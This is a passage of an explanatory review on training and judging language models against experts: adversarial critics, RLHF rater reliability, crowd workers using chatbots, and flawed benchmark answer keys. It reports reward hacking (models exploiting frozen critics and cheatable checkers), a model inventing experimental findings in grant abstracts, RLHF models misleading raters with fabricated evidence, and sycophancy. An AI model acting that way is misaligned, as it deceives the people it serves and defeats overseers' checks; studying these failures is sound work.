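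*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, whose 2014 generative adversarial networks used the same game to produce images. The result is Bayes' rule with even prior odds. The critic uses an answer to infer who produced it, unlike someone who trusts a name and judges the answer's quality by its source.

The formula doesn't include correctness, but it can reward it indirectly. If experts give the right answer 90% of the time and the model gives it 30% of the time, that answer gets a reward of 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. A mistake that the model makes 20% of the time and experts make 1% of the time gets about 0.05. The model therefore learns to give the right answer, because experts give it more often than the model does.

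Once the two distributions match, D is 1/2 for every answer, so no answer scores above the average and the training signal disappears. An average reward of 1/2 is also the most the model can get against an optimal critic. The average reward is the sum of p_model · p_expert / (p_expert + p_model) over all answers, and no term can exceed (p_expert + p_model)/4. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the sum is at most 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only if the model gives every answer exactly as often as the experts do. A model that answers better than the experts therefore gets a lower average reward than one that matches them.

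In practice the signal gets noisy before it disappears. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that a critic forced to name a source will end up guessing, which makes the model's rewards random and training unstable.

### From robot control to language models

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, 2016) for control tasks such as making a simulated body walk. A learner that only copies the expert sees only situations the expert got into, so its first mistake puts it in a situation it hasn't seen. GAIL trains the learner on its own behaviour, including its mistakes. Copying causes a similar problem for a language model, because each word it writes depends on the words it has already written.

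Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, uses no separate critic. In each round, the model from the previous round answers the prompts. SPIN pairs each answer with a human-written one and always treats the human answer as chosen and the model's as rejected, whatever the two contain. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the frozen copy. When the model writes just as the humans do, the chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution, and their effects on the model cancel on average.

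Cai and colleagues used a method closely related to SPIN as a baseline. They ran three rounds of DPO with the expert's answer always labelled as better than the model's own. The method did badly on reasoning problems. On an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy was 40.4% after the first round and 32.2% after the third. On a set of general mathematics problems, a 7B model never scored above 36.9%, although it had scored 44.2% before any training.

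### Tasks where a checker could keep score

To test whether a critic learns to recognize correct answers, researchers can train on questions with checkable answers and use the checker only for the final test. Cai and colleagues did this in November 2025 with Qwen 2.5 models. In their method, one language model both answers the questions and acts as the critic. As the critic, it reads a question with the expert's answer and the model's answer, reasons in writing, and then either says which answer is the expert's or declares a tie. One task was a puzzle in which four given numbers must be combined to make 24, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the expert. They also used mathematics problems from DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 questions with known answers.

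Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues presented Reinforced Adversarial Learning in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (October 2026). A critic looks at one answer at a time, and the probability it assigns to the answer being an expert's is the entire reward. The critic is a separate model, so it can be much larger than the model being trained. They tested the method on multiplying four-digit numbers, on a version of the number puzzle in which the model writes its solution into a program, and on working out a molecule's formula from a line of text that describes its structure.

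| Task and size of the trained model | Study | Copying expert answers | Critic as the only reward | Checker as the only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers, 1.5B | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7B | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Four-digit multiplication, 0.6B | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Number puzzle in code, 1.7B | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
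| Molecular formulas, 8B | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except that the puzzle in code gives a credit of 0.2 for a readable solution that fails.

A critic trained only to recognise an answer's source was thus nearly as useful as a checker, and sometimes just as useful. On multiplication and the puzzle in code, its lead over the checker is within the margin of error, and Bou and colleagues trained with the critic for longer than they trained the baselines. On molecular formulas the lead is real, though plain copying beat both. Bou and colleagues suggest that the critic helps there because a checker that only marks answers right or wrong gives the model nothing to learn from when every sampled answer is wrong, while a critic can still score a near miss above a wild guess.

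The size of the critic mattered a great deal. On the puzzle in code, the trained model reached 71.8 with a critic its own size and 87.8 with a 32B critic. Some critics also got hints in their instructions, which describe the expert answers as exact products for multiplication and list the rules of a valid solution for the puzzle. The molecule critic got no such hint, so its result is the best evidence that a critic can learn from examples what makes an answer right.

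Damani and colleagues got the opposite result on a harder task. They trained a 7B model to repair faulty programs, with human programmers' repairs as the expert answers. When the critic was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits like a human's, but its repairs worked no more often than before. It is easy to see how much of a program has changed, but finding out whether it works requires tracing it carefully or running it. Their critic classified each repair without reasoning first. In the DeepMath experiments, a critic that wasn't allowed to reason ended up calling every comparison a tie. So a critic can replace a checker only if it can work out for itself whether an answer is right.

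Damani and colleagues therefore multiply the critic's score by the result of a real test. A repair that fails the test gets no reward, however human it looks, and among repairs that pass, the more human-looking ones get a larger reward. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small. A model trained on the test results alone was about as accurate but tended to rewrite the whole program. Adding the critic also helps when the checker is weak. On a puzzle whose checker could be cheated, a model trained on the checker alone ended up cheating, while adding the critic raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

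### Tasks without a checker

These methods are meant for work that nobody can score by rule. Cai and colleagues trained models on about 40,000 published poems, each paired with a prompt written by GPT-5, and had GPT-5 compare the results with the originals. The 7B model's poems won 25.0% of these comparisons, against 5.9% for a model that simply copied the poets. A perfect imitator would win about half the time, so the poets were still well ahead.

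*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, November 2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation, in which the expert is another model. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 chat prompts, and smaller Qwen and Llama students learned to write answers that would pass for the teacher's. A critic scores each answer and trains on the loss used for reward models in RLHF, with the teacher's answer always labelled as the better one. When GPT-4o graded the results, a 14B student rose from 50.0 to 52.1, while plain copying reached 50.6 and the teacher scored 51.7. In most comparisons, human raters preferred the students trained this way more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

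The student may not have overtaken its teacher. Its answers averaged 439 tokens and the teacher's 329, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. The researchers also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which version of each student to report. None of these tests checked whether the answers were true.

Bou and colleagues used the least checkable task. They gave a 32B model the titles of research grants from the US National Institutes of Health and trained it to write the abstracts, with real abstracts as the expert answers and a 235B model as the critic. Evaluators then saw a real abstract beside a generated one and had to say which was generated. Five AI judges picked the wrong one 35% of the time, against at most 4% for other models' abstracts. People who had a biomedical doctorate or were working towards one picked the wrong one 55% of the time, no better than chance. They were wrong 37% of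 the time for abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the commercial models tested.

As training went on, the model began to base the hypotheses in its abstracts on preliminary findings. In one abstract, it wrote that a new kidney treatment had worked better in mice than the most advanced drug in development. The model had been given only a title, so it had made the finding up. Real applicants cite preliminary findings from actual experiments, and the critic rewards text that resembles theirs, but no critic can tell from the text whether an experiment took place. Like the critic, the human evaluators were asked to identify the source of the abstracts, so their errors don't show that the proposed research was any good.

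### Keeping the model from exploiting the critic

If the critic stops learning, the model soon learns to write answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Chi and colleagues trained a critic, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the critic kept training, they did not see this in thousands of steps. Bou and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as a frozen critic for a model being trained to write biomedical abstracts. Haiku had information about the intended field and a real abstract for comparison each time. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. With a 14B critic that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and they remained varied.

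A critic that keeps learning can also forget. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the model cycled through a few tricks, returning to each after the critic had stopped detecting it. They now draw half of the critic's training material from a store of past answers. Without that store, a 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Their tie option handles the noise near the end of training. A critic that guesses is right half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, while a tie on the mathematics tasks has a reward of 0.55, so the critic gets a higher average reward by declaring a tie than by guessing. After about 150 steps, it declared a tie in roughly 70% of comparisons.

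The critic can also be too good. If it recognises all of the model's answers, they all get rewards near zero, and the model learns as little as it would from a critic that guesses. Bou and colleagues skip the critic's updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, 75% in most experiments. For the grant abstracts, they also took rewards from a slowly moving average of recent critics, so that the target would change more gradually. Chi and colleagues first gave the student and the critic a round of ordinary training. Without the critic's part of that training, the student did no better than with plain copying. Even with such measures, training swung back and forth on the poems and the grant abstracts.

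### When the expert is wrong

The puzzle experiments could not show what happens when an expert makes a mistake, as experts do in other settings, because the researchers had removed the mistakes. Cai and colleagues discarded puzzles that GPT-5 could not solve. Bou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the solutions and kept only those that a program had confirmed.

Suppose a tax rate changed last year, and 70% of the expert answers on it still use the old rate. The model uses the new rate 90% of the time. The optimal critic then assigns

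D(new rate) = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25,
D(old rate) = 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875.

The correct answer identifies the model as its source, so the wrong one receives three and a half times as much reward. Training therefore pushes the model towards wrong answers until, like the expert, it is right only 30% of the time.

The model learns to copy experts' mistakes only if the critic can recognise the questions on which experts go wrong. If their mistakes are rare and follow no pattern, the critic does best by treating correct answers as the experts' on every question, and the model will learn to answer correctly even where the experts were wrong. But this works only while the model is less accurate than the experts. Suppose the critic can tell right from wrong but can't predict the experts' mistakes, and the experts are right 90% of the time. When the model is right 60% of the time, a right answer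 earns 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60 and a wrong one earns 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.20. When the model is right 95% of the time, a right answer earns 0.49 and a wrong one earns 0.67. The reward favours wrong answers once the model's accuracy passes 90%, so it can't train the model to be more accurate than the experts.

Cai and colleagues instruct their mathematics critic to determine which of two answers is correct, but they reward it for picking the expert's. If the expert is wrong, a critic that works through the problem properly loses the reward.

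Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar changed what the critic learns from in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (first appeared October 2025). Their method, R-AIRL, works on written-out reasoning. The positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any model reasoning that reaches the expert's result. The negative examples are model reasoning that reaches a different result and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted. Both groups contain text from the expert and the model, so the critic can no longer separate them by style alone.

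On school mathematics problems, a 3B model reached 31% accuracy when the labels recorded only who had written the reasoning, and 56% when they recorded whether the result matched the expert's. The correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and inserting errors raised it to 0.54. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the best version of R-AIRL beat plain copying in seven.

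R-AIRL no longer penalises an answer just because the model wrote it, but it does penalise answers that disagree with the expert's. If the expert's answer to a tax question uses an outdated rate, the model's correct answer goes into the negative group. The method compares results, which is most of what an ordinary answer checker does, so it needs answers short enough to compare and cannot help with poems.

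### Where imitation makes sense

Rewarding a model for resembling experts is reasonable if no checker exists and the experts are reliably better than the model at the kind of question it has to answer. Poetry met both conditions in the experiments of Cai and colleagues. On DeepMath the experts' answers were also good, but a checker existed, and using it added almost nine percentage points to the 7B model's score. When a checker covers only part of what matters, multiplying its result by the critic's score keeps the experts' habits from outweighing correctness.

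The developer also has to notice when the model catches up with the experts, and the critic's accuracy is a poor guide to that. Accuracy near 50% may mean that the model has become as good as the experts, or only that it has learned to fool this critic. In some of their runs, Fanconi and colleagues saw the learned reward rise while the share of correct answers did not. The developer could tell which had happened by checking a sample of the model's answers.

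None of these experiments measured what happens to a model's correct answers on questions that the expert got wrong. This would be easy to test on the multiplication task by replacing a tenth of the expert products with wrong ones, first at random and then by a rule, such as whenever the first number ends in 7, and checking how often the trained model is right on those questions. By the calculation above, the random errors should do little harm until the model is right about 90% of the time, while the rule-based errors should teach it to multiply wrongly whenever the rule applies.

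## Human raters and experts as the standard of correctness in RLHF

A rater in RLHF only has to recognise the better of two answers, while an expert whose answers a model imitates has to write good ones. Ratings are therefore much cheaper to collect, but a rater can pick an answer without finding out whether it is true.

### From a choice to a training label

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) documents an early example, the training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants took a test in which they ranked answers, flagged sensitive text and wrote replies to delicate requests. OpenAI scored the first two tasks against its researchers' own judgements, which it treated as the correct answers, with a rough cutoff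 of 75% agreement.

A contractor then saw a prompt with between four and nine answers and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of K answers implies K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so nine answers give 36. The reward model trained on all the pairs from one ranking together, with the loss

−[2/(K(K − 1))] · Σ log σ(r(w) − r(l)),

where the sum runs over the pairs, w is the answer ranked higher and l the one ranked lower. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually nothing to aggregate. The label also didn't record whether the contractor had looked anything up. While collecting training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, and only in the final evaluations did truthfulness and harmlessness take priority.

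The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group who had produced none of it agreed on 77.3%. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose data it was not trained on 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as contractors agreed with one another. The main test of the finished model was also which answers contractors preferred, and they chose those of a 1.3B InstructGPT model over those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. None of these percentages measures how often the preferred answer was correct.

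### Specialists

For harder work, developers now pay people with professional experience. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked specialists from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to compare finished pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. The specialists agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's contractors had in 2022. The specialists' tasks were harder, so their experience may still have helped, but hiring experts evidently doesn't eliminate disagreement.

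Specialists also write criteria for others to apply. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians helped write lists of what a good reply to a medical question should contain, and an AI judge scores replies against the lists. The judge examines the content of each reply, but it accepts the physicians' criteria without checking them.

High agreement can be misleading if nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when to ask before acting, two reviewers judged 200 actions. One marked 197 correct and 3 uncertain, the other 192 correct and 8 incorrect, and they agreed on 95.5% of the actions. But two people handing out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 94.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

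(0.955 − 0.946)/(1 − 0.946) ≈ 0.17.

The first reviewer marked no actions as incorrect, so the reviewers never agreed that an action was wrong. They disagreed about how to classify an action that was safer than the expected one. The researchers released the labels but did not use correctness as a validated measure.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

If two raters choose between two answers, each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 72.6% then implies a is about 0.84. With three or more raters, a developer can estimate each one's accuracy separately.

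*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate raters' error rates when the right answers are unknown, using doctors assessing patients as its example. In the model, every item has a true class that nobody observes. Each rater has a table showing how likely they are to give each verdict for each true class, and the raters' verdicts are independent given the true class. The algorithm starts from a guess at the true classes, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's table as if the guess were right, uses the tables to calculate new probabilities for the true classes, and repeats these two steps until the estimates converge.

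Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same 100 pairs of answers. For simplicity, assume that the first answer is better in half the pairs and that each rater wrongly picks the first answer as often as the second.

| Verdicts | Number of pairs | Final probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 44 | 0.98 |
| Ana and Ben against Cleo | 30 | 0.96 |
| Ana and Cleo against Ben | 14 | 0.77 |
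| Ben and Cleo against Ana | 12 | 0.40 |

Ana is in the majority on 88 pairs, Ben on 86 and Cleo on 70. The algorithm starts with these figures as estimates of their accuracy, then revises them to 90%, 80% and 60%.

A direct calculation gives the same result. For independent raters with accuracies a₁ and a₂, 2 × agreement rate − 1 equals (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). Ana and Ben agree on 74 pairs, Ana and Cleo on 58, and Ben and Cleo on 56, so the three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For Ana, (2a − 1)² is therefore 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, and a is 0.9.

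When Ben and Cleo outvote Ana, she is still probably right. The best policy here is to follow Ana and ignore the other two, because she is right 90% of the time and the majority is right only 87.6% of the time.

In another version of the example, Ben and Cleo both pick the more confident answer, which is the better one 70% of the time. Ana checks the facts and is right 95% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to confidence. Ben and Cleo always agree, and Ana agrees with each of them on 68% of pairs. The same calculation estimates Ben's and Cleo's accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 68%. More pairs would make these estimates more precise but not correct them. Ben and Cleo together provide no more evidence than one of them alone, just as Goldman's disciple, who believes whatever the expert believes, adds no evidence to the expert's. But the model is based on the assumption that they judged independently,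 so their agreement raises their estimated accuracy.

Even if the raters' errors are independent, the developer can't tell from verdicts alone whether three raters are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time or wrong that often, so the developer has to assume that raters are mostly right. Checking a few of the answers directly solves both problems. Someone who verifies 50 of the pairs will find Ben and Cleo wrong on about 15 of them.

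### Inferring how careful a user is

Chat services occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. The users know what they wanted, and the labels cost almost nothing, but many users click without reading. Nobody else rates the same pair of answers, so the developer can't compare raters as Dawid and Skene did.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, A and B, with A the stronger. Let p be the probability that people prefer A's answer to a given prompt. A user with attentiveness η, a number from 0 to 1, picks A's answer with probability

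1/2 + η(p − 1/2).

A user with attentiveness η = 0 picks either answer with equal probability, while one with η = 1 chooses as the population would. The average of p over prompts is A's overall win rate, μ. An algorithm like Dawid and Skene's then estimates how attentiveness varies among users and how attentive each one probably is. The developer trains only on the attentive users' labels, which improved the models in Cai and Li's experiments.

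Suppose a fully attentive user picks A with probability μ = 0.7, and a user is equally likely to be fully attentive or to choose by coin toss. If the user picks A in 14 of 20 comparisons, the odds are (0.7/0.5)¹⁴ × (0.3/0.5)⁶, or about 5 to 1, in favour of attentive. If the user picks A in only 10, the odds are nearly 6 to 1 against attentive.

The calculation uses no information about the prompts or the answers. If a user picks A all 20 times because they always click the longer answer, it gives odds of more than 800 to 1 that they are attentive. If a careful user rightly picks A only eight times because their questions happen to suit B, it gives odds of about 31 to 1 that they are careless. Cai and Li assume for most of their analysis that μ is the same for everyone. Where it differs between users, they suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

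μ can't be estimated from the clicks either, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a mostly careless one (η = 0.2) with μ = 1 both pick A 60% of the time. Cai and Li would therefore estimate μ separately, from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. With 40 such labels and a true win rate of 70%, the estimate would typically be off by about seven percentage points. Expert approval is thus the standard, and users count as careful if they agree with it on average.

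### When approval rises and correctness does not

Even when all the raters are attentive humans, training on their approval can reward answers for seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

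In a later post on the forum LessWrong, reviewers of the experiment's code attributed much of the result to bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, the effect did not appear. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The reviewers did not dispute that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

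Other evidence suggests that raters mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness. Crowd workers underestimated the number of factual errors in the more assertive ones.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become flattering and too agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), the company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had found the model slightly off before the release, but OpenAI released it because its evaluations and a trial with users looked good. None of its evaluations specifically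 measured sycophancy.

### Whether the rater was a person

A platform that calls its workers "verified humans" has usually checked an identity document or a bank account. This shows that a person owns the account, but that person may have copied the task into a chatbot.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarise medical abstracts. Using the workers' keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise AI-written text, they estimated that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. But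 workers who were asked not to use them also included fewer of the essential keywords in their summaries, so trying to ensure that the work is done by humans may make it worse.

Later studies suggest the problem has lasted. Zhang, Xu and Alvero, in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), found that 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. Westwood, in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of the attention checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents.

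All of these studies concern writing or surveys. AI use is probably harder to detect in preference labels, because a label is a single click and leaves no text for a classifier to examine. The statistical methods above also fail when raters consult the same chatbot, because those raters share its errors and agree with one another. The Dawid–Skene model then rates them as highly accurate, as it did Ben and Cleo. A developer who pays for human labels to correct an AI judge may therefore get labels that another AI produced.

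### TASTE: experts as the only standard

For some questions, checking a sample of the experts' verdicts is too expensive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research, and counts an answer as right if it matches an experienced researcher's preference. The work started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship run by Anthropic, each planned as four months' work for one or two people with up to $15,000 of computing a month. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred the questions behind them and wrote new proposals. Carrying out the 50 new proposals used in the benchmark on the same scale would take at least 200 months of labour and as much as $3 million of computing.

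Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences between proposals written for the same question matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, they matched 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the researcher reported strong confidence. The final 92 pairs come from those high-confidence judgements and include only proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with the labels on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time.

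Recordings of the discussions show that some disagreements came from mistakes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. In another 23% the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no check could settle, even in principle.

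The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the weakest matched about 41%. Only Fable 5 scored higher than guessing would explain, and the margin was narrow.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs, and the real range is wider because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Most of the differences between models are therefore uninformative. A score far below that range would be informative, because a model can reliably pick the proposal the raters rejected only if it can detect some of what they respond to. Fable 5 seems to have come close to such a score on part of the benchmark. According to the announcement of *TASTE* on LessWrong, it matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it matched only about 4 of the 18 labels on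 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The instructions asked people and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway in their written justifications. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

The comparison between models and people also favours people. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that human agreement beat chance only after discussion, which the models did not have. Hasan Baig agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, too little to form a considered opinion, and added that the models had also had little time and no web search.

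If one proposal in each pair is better, and the label and a second researcher are equally likely to be right, with independent errors, then 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. A judge who always picked the better proposal would then score 87%, and a model that scored 60% would be picking the better one about 64% of the time. But if the researchers share a mistake, comparing their labels wouldn't expose it. The ten researchers came from two organisations and work in one young field. If they all overrate a fashionable technique, a model that judged it correctly would lose points on every pair where the overrating changed the label.

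Models sometimes agree with experts more closely than this. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. The ideas came from six systems, so their quality may have varied more than in TASTE, where a single system wrote every proposal.

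## Benchmarks whose answers were written or approved by experts

Most benchmarks ask for something definite, such as a number, a formula or a working program, unlike TASTE, where experts can only say which proposal they prefer. Typically an expert writes each question and its reference answer, other experts approve them, and a program or an AI judge counts how many of a model's answers match. A model that scores 80% has matched the experts' answers on 80% of the questions. To conclude that it was right on 80%, we have to assume that the experts were right on every question.

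*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. An AI judge receives the reference answer and the model's response, with instructions to decide only whether they match, not to solve the problem itself. This leaves less room for the biases that AI judges show when they rate answers freely, but a model that correctly disagrees with a wrong reference answer loses the point.

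### When a model and the key disagree

A benchmark's key is its full set of reference answers. Suppose the key is right on 95% of the questions and a model on 90%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. Out of 10,000 questions, only the key is right on 950, only the model is right on 450, and both are wrong on 50. They disagree on all 1,450 of these questions, and the key is right on about 66% of them.

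Now suppose the model improves to 99%. The key is right and the model wrong on only 95 questions, the model is right and the key wrong on 495, and both are wrong on 5. The key is right in 95 of 595 disagreements, or about 16%. In general, if the key is right with probability k and the model with probability m, the key is right in a share

k(1 − m) / (1 − km)

of their disagreements. For a key that is right 95% of the time, this gives the following.

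| Accuracy of the model | Score against the key | Disagreements where the key is right | Disagreements where the model is right | Disagreements where neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% | 49% | 3% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 16% | 83% | 1% |

The answer key is equally accurate in every row, but as the model's errors get rarer, the key is more often the one that is wrong when the two disagree. The benchmark also understates progress among highly accurate models. When a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, its error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, but the share of its answers marked wrong falls only from 14.5% to about 6%. Even a perfect model would score 95%.

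Random errors in the key multiply every model's score by the same k, so apart from chance they do not change the ranking of models. Errors that favour particular models distort the ranking. The calculation also assumes that a model's wrong answer never matches a wrong answer in the key. This is nearly true when the answer is a long number, but on a true-or-false question two wrong answers always match. An expert and a model may also have learned the same mistake from the same textbook. The model then earns a point for the mistake, and anyone who checks only the disagreements will miss it.

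### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the exam from questions that specialists submitted. Each question first went to several leading models and moved on to review only if they did badly on it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate training then rated these and suggested changes, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. Phan and colleagues explain that a reviewer did not have to verify a worked solution if that would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions take a specialist far longer, so much of the answer key relies on trust in the people who wrote it.

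Screening the questions with models made this riskier. Suppose, using invented figures, that the question writers' answers were right 95% of the time and the screening models could answer 80% of the questions. Of 1,000 submissions, 50 have a wrong reference answer, and all 50 pass the screen because the models never match that answer. The other 950 have a right reference answer, and only the 190 that the models get wrong pass. Of the 240 questions that remain, 50 have wrong answers, or 21%. In general, keeping only the questions that models fail concentrates the writers' mistakes, which the reviewers then have to catch.

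The experts evidently missed many errors in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading when judged against published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Comparing an answer with the literature is a check, but it still relies on a source, and published papers can be mistaken too.

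The exam's makers did their own review and estimated that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question. Part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how much dissent each review required.

If we treat 18% as the share of wrong answers, the formula shows that the key is right in fewer disagreements as models improve. When a model is right 10% of the time, roughly the level of the best models when the exam appeared, the key is right in about 80% of its disagreements with the model. When a model is right 90% of the time, that share falls to about 31%. A key with that many errors could show that the models of early 2025 were weak, but it cannot separate two models that both answer nearly every question correctly.

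The most thorough review is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For each of the 2,500 questions, outside specialists judged the problem, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several strong models also made eight attempts at each question, to show where their answers differed most from the answer key. An internal group of experts then made the final decision and passed 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams each proposed a correction, and the internal experts chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 unresolved.

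More than 27% of the exam's answers may have been right, because a question could need repair even when its answer was correct. More than half of the defect categories that Zhai and colleagues recorded, including unnecessary steps, concern the worked solution, which does not affect the score. The 689 uncertain questions include some from fields where the reviewers saw no objective way to decide what was correct. Model scores are a better measure of how much the faults mattered. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average with the revised version, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose statement or answer had been wrong.

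The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists it in place of the original exam among the nine tests in the firm's index of model ability.

### Physics questions that a strong model kept failing

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated why the latest models scored below 50% on some leading physics benchmarks even though physicists who used them in their own work found them very capable. One of these benchmarks was the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that need no image. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each question, stopping when the grader accepted an answer. The grader accepted none of the model's answers to 98 questions. Physics PhD students then reviewed those 98 questions and sorted them by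 what was at fault.

The reviewers found that the question or the reference answer was defective in 86 cases. In 4 others the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in 8 the model was wrong. The 86 defective cases make up 43% of all 202 questions, and the reviewers did not check the 104 questions that the model had got right at least once.

One of the 86 concerns four stars. To one observer, the angle between any two of them looks the same. To a second observer, moving relative to the first, stars 1 and 2 are 90° apart and star 3 is 135° from both. The question asks for

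(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄),

where θ₁₄ is the angle that the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ the angle between stars 3 and 4. The reference answer was −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the top nor the bottom of this fraction can be negative, and −√2 is impossible.

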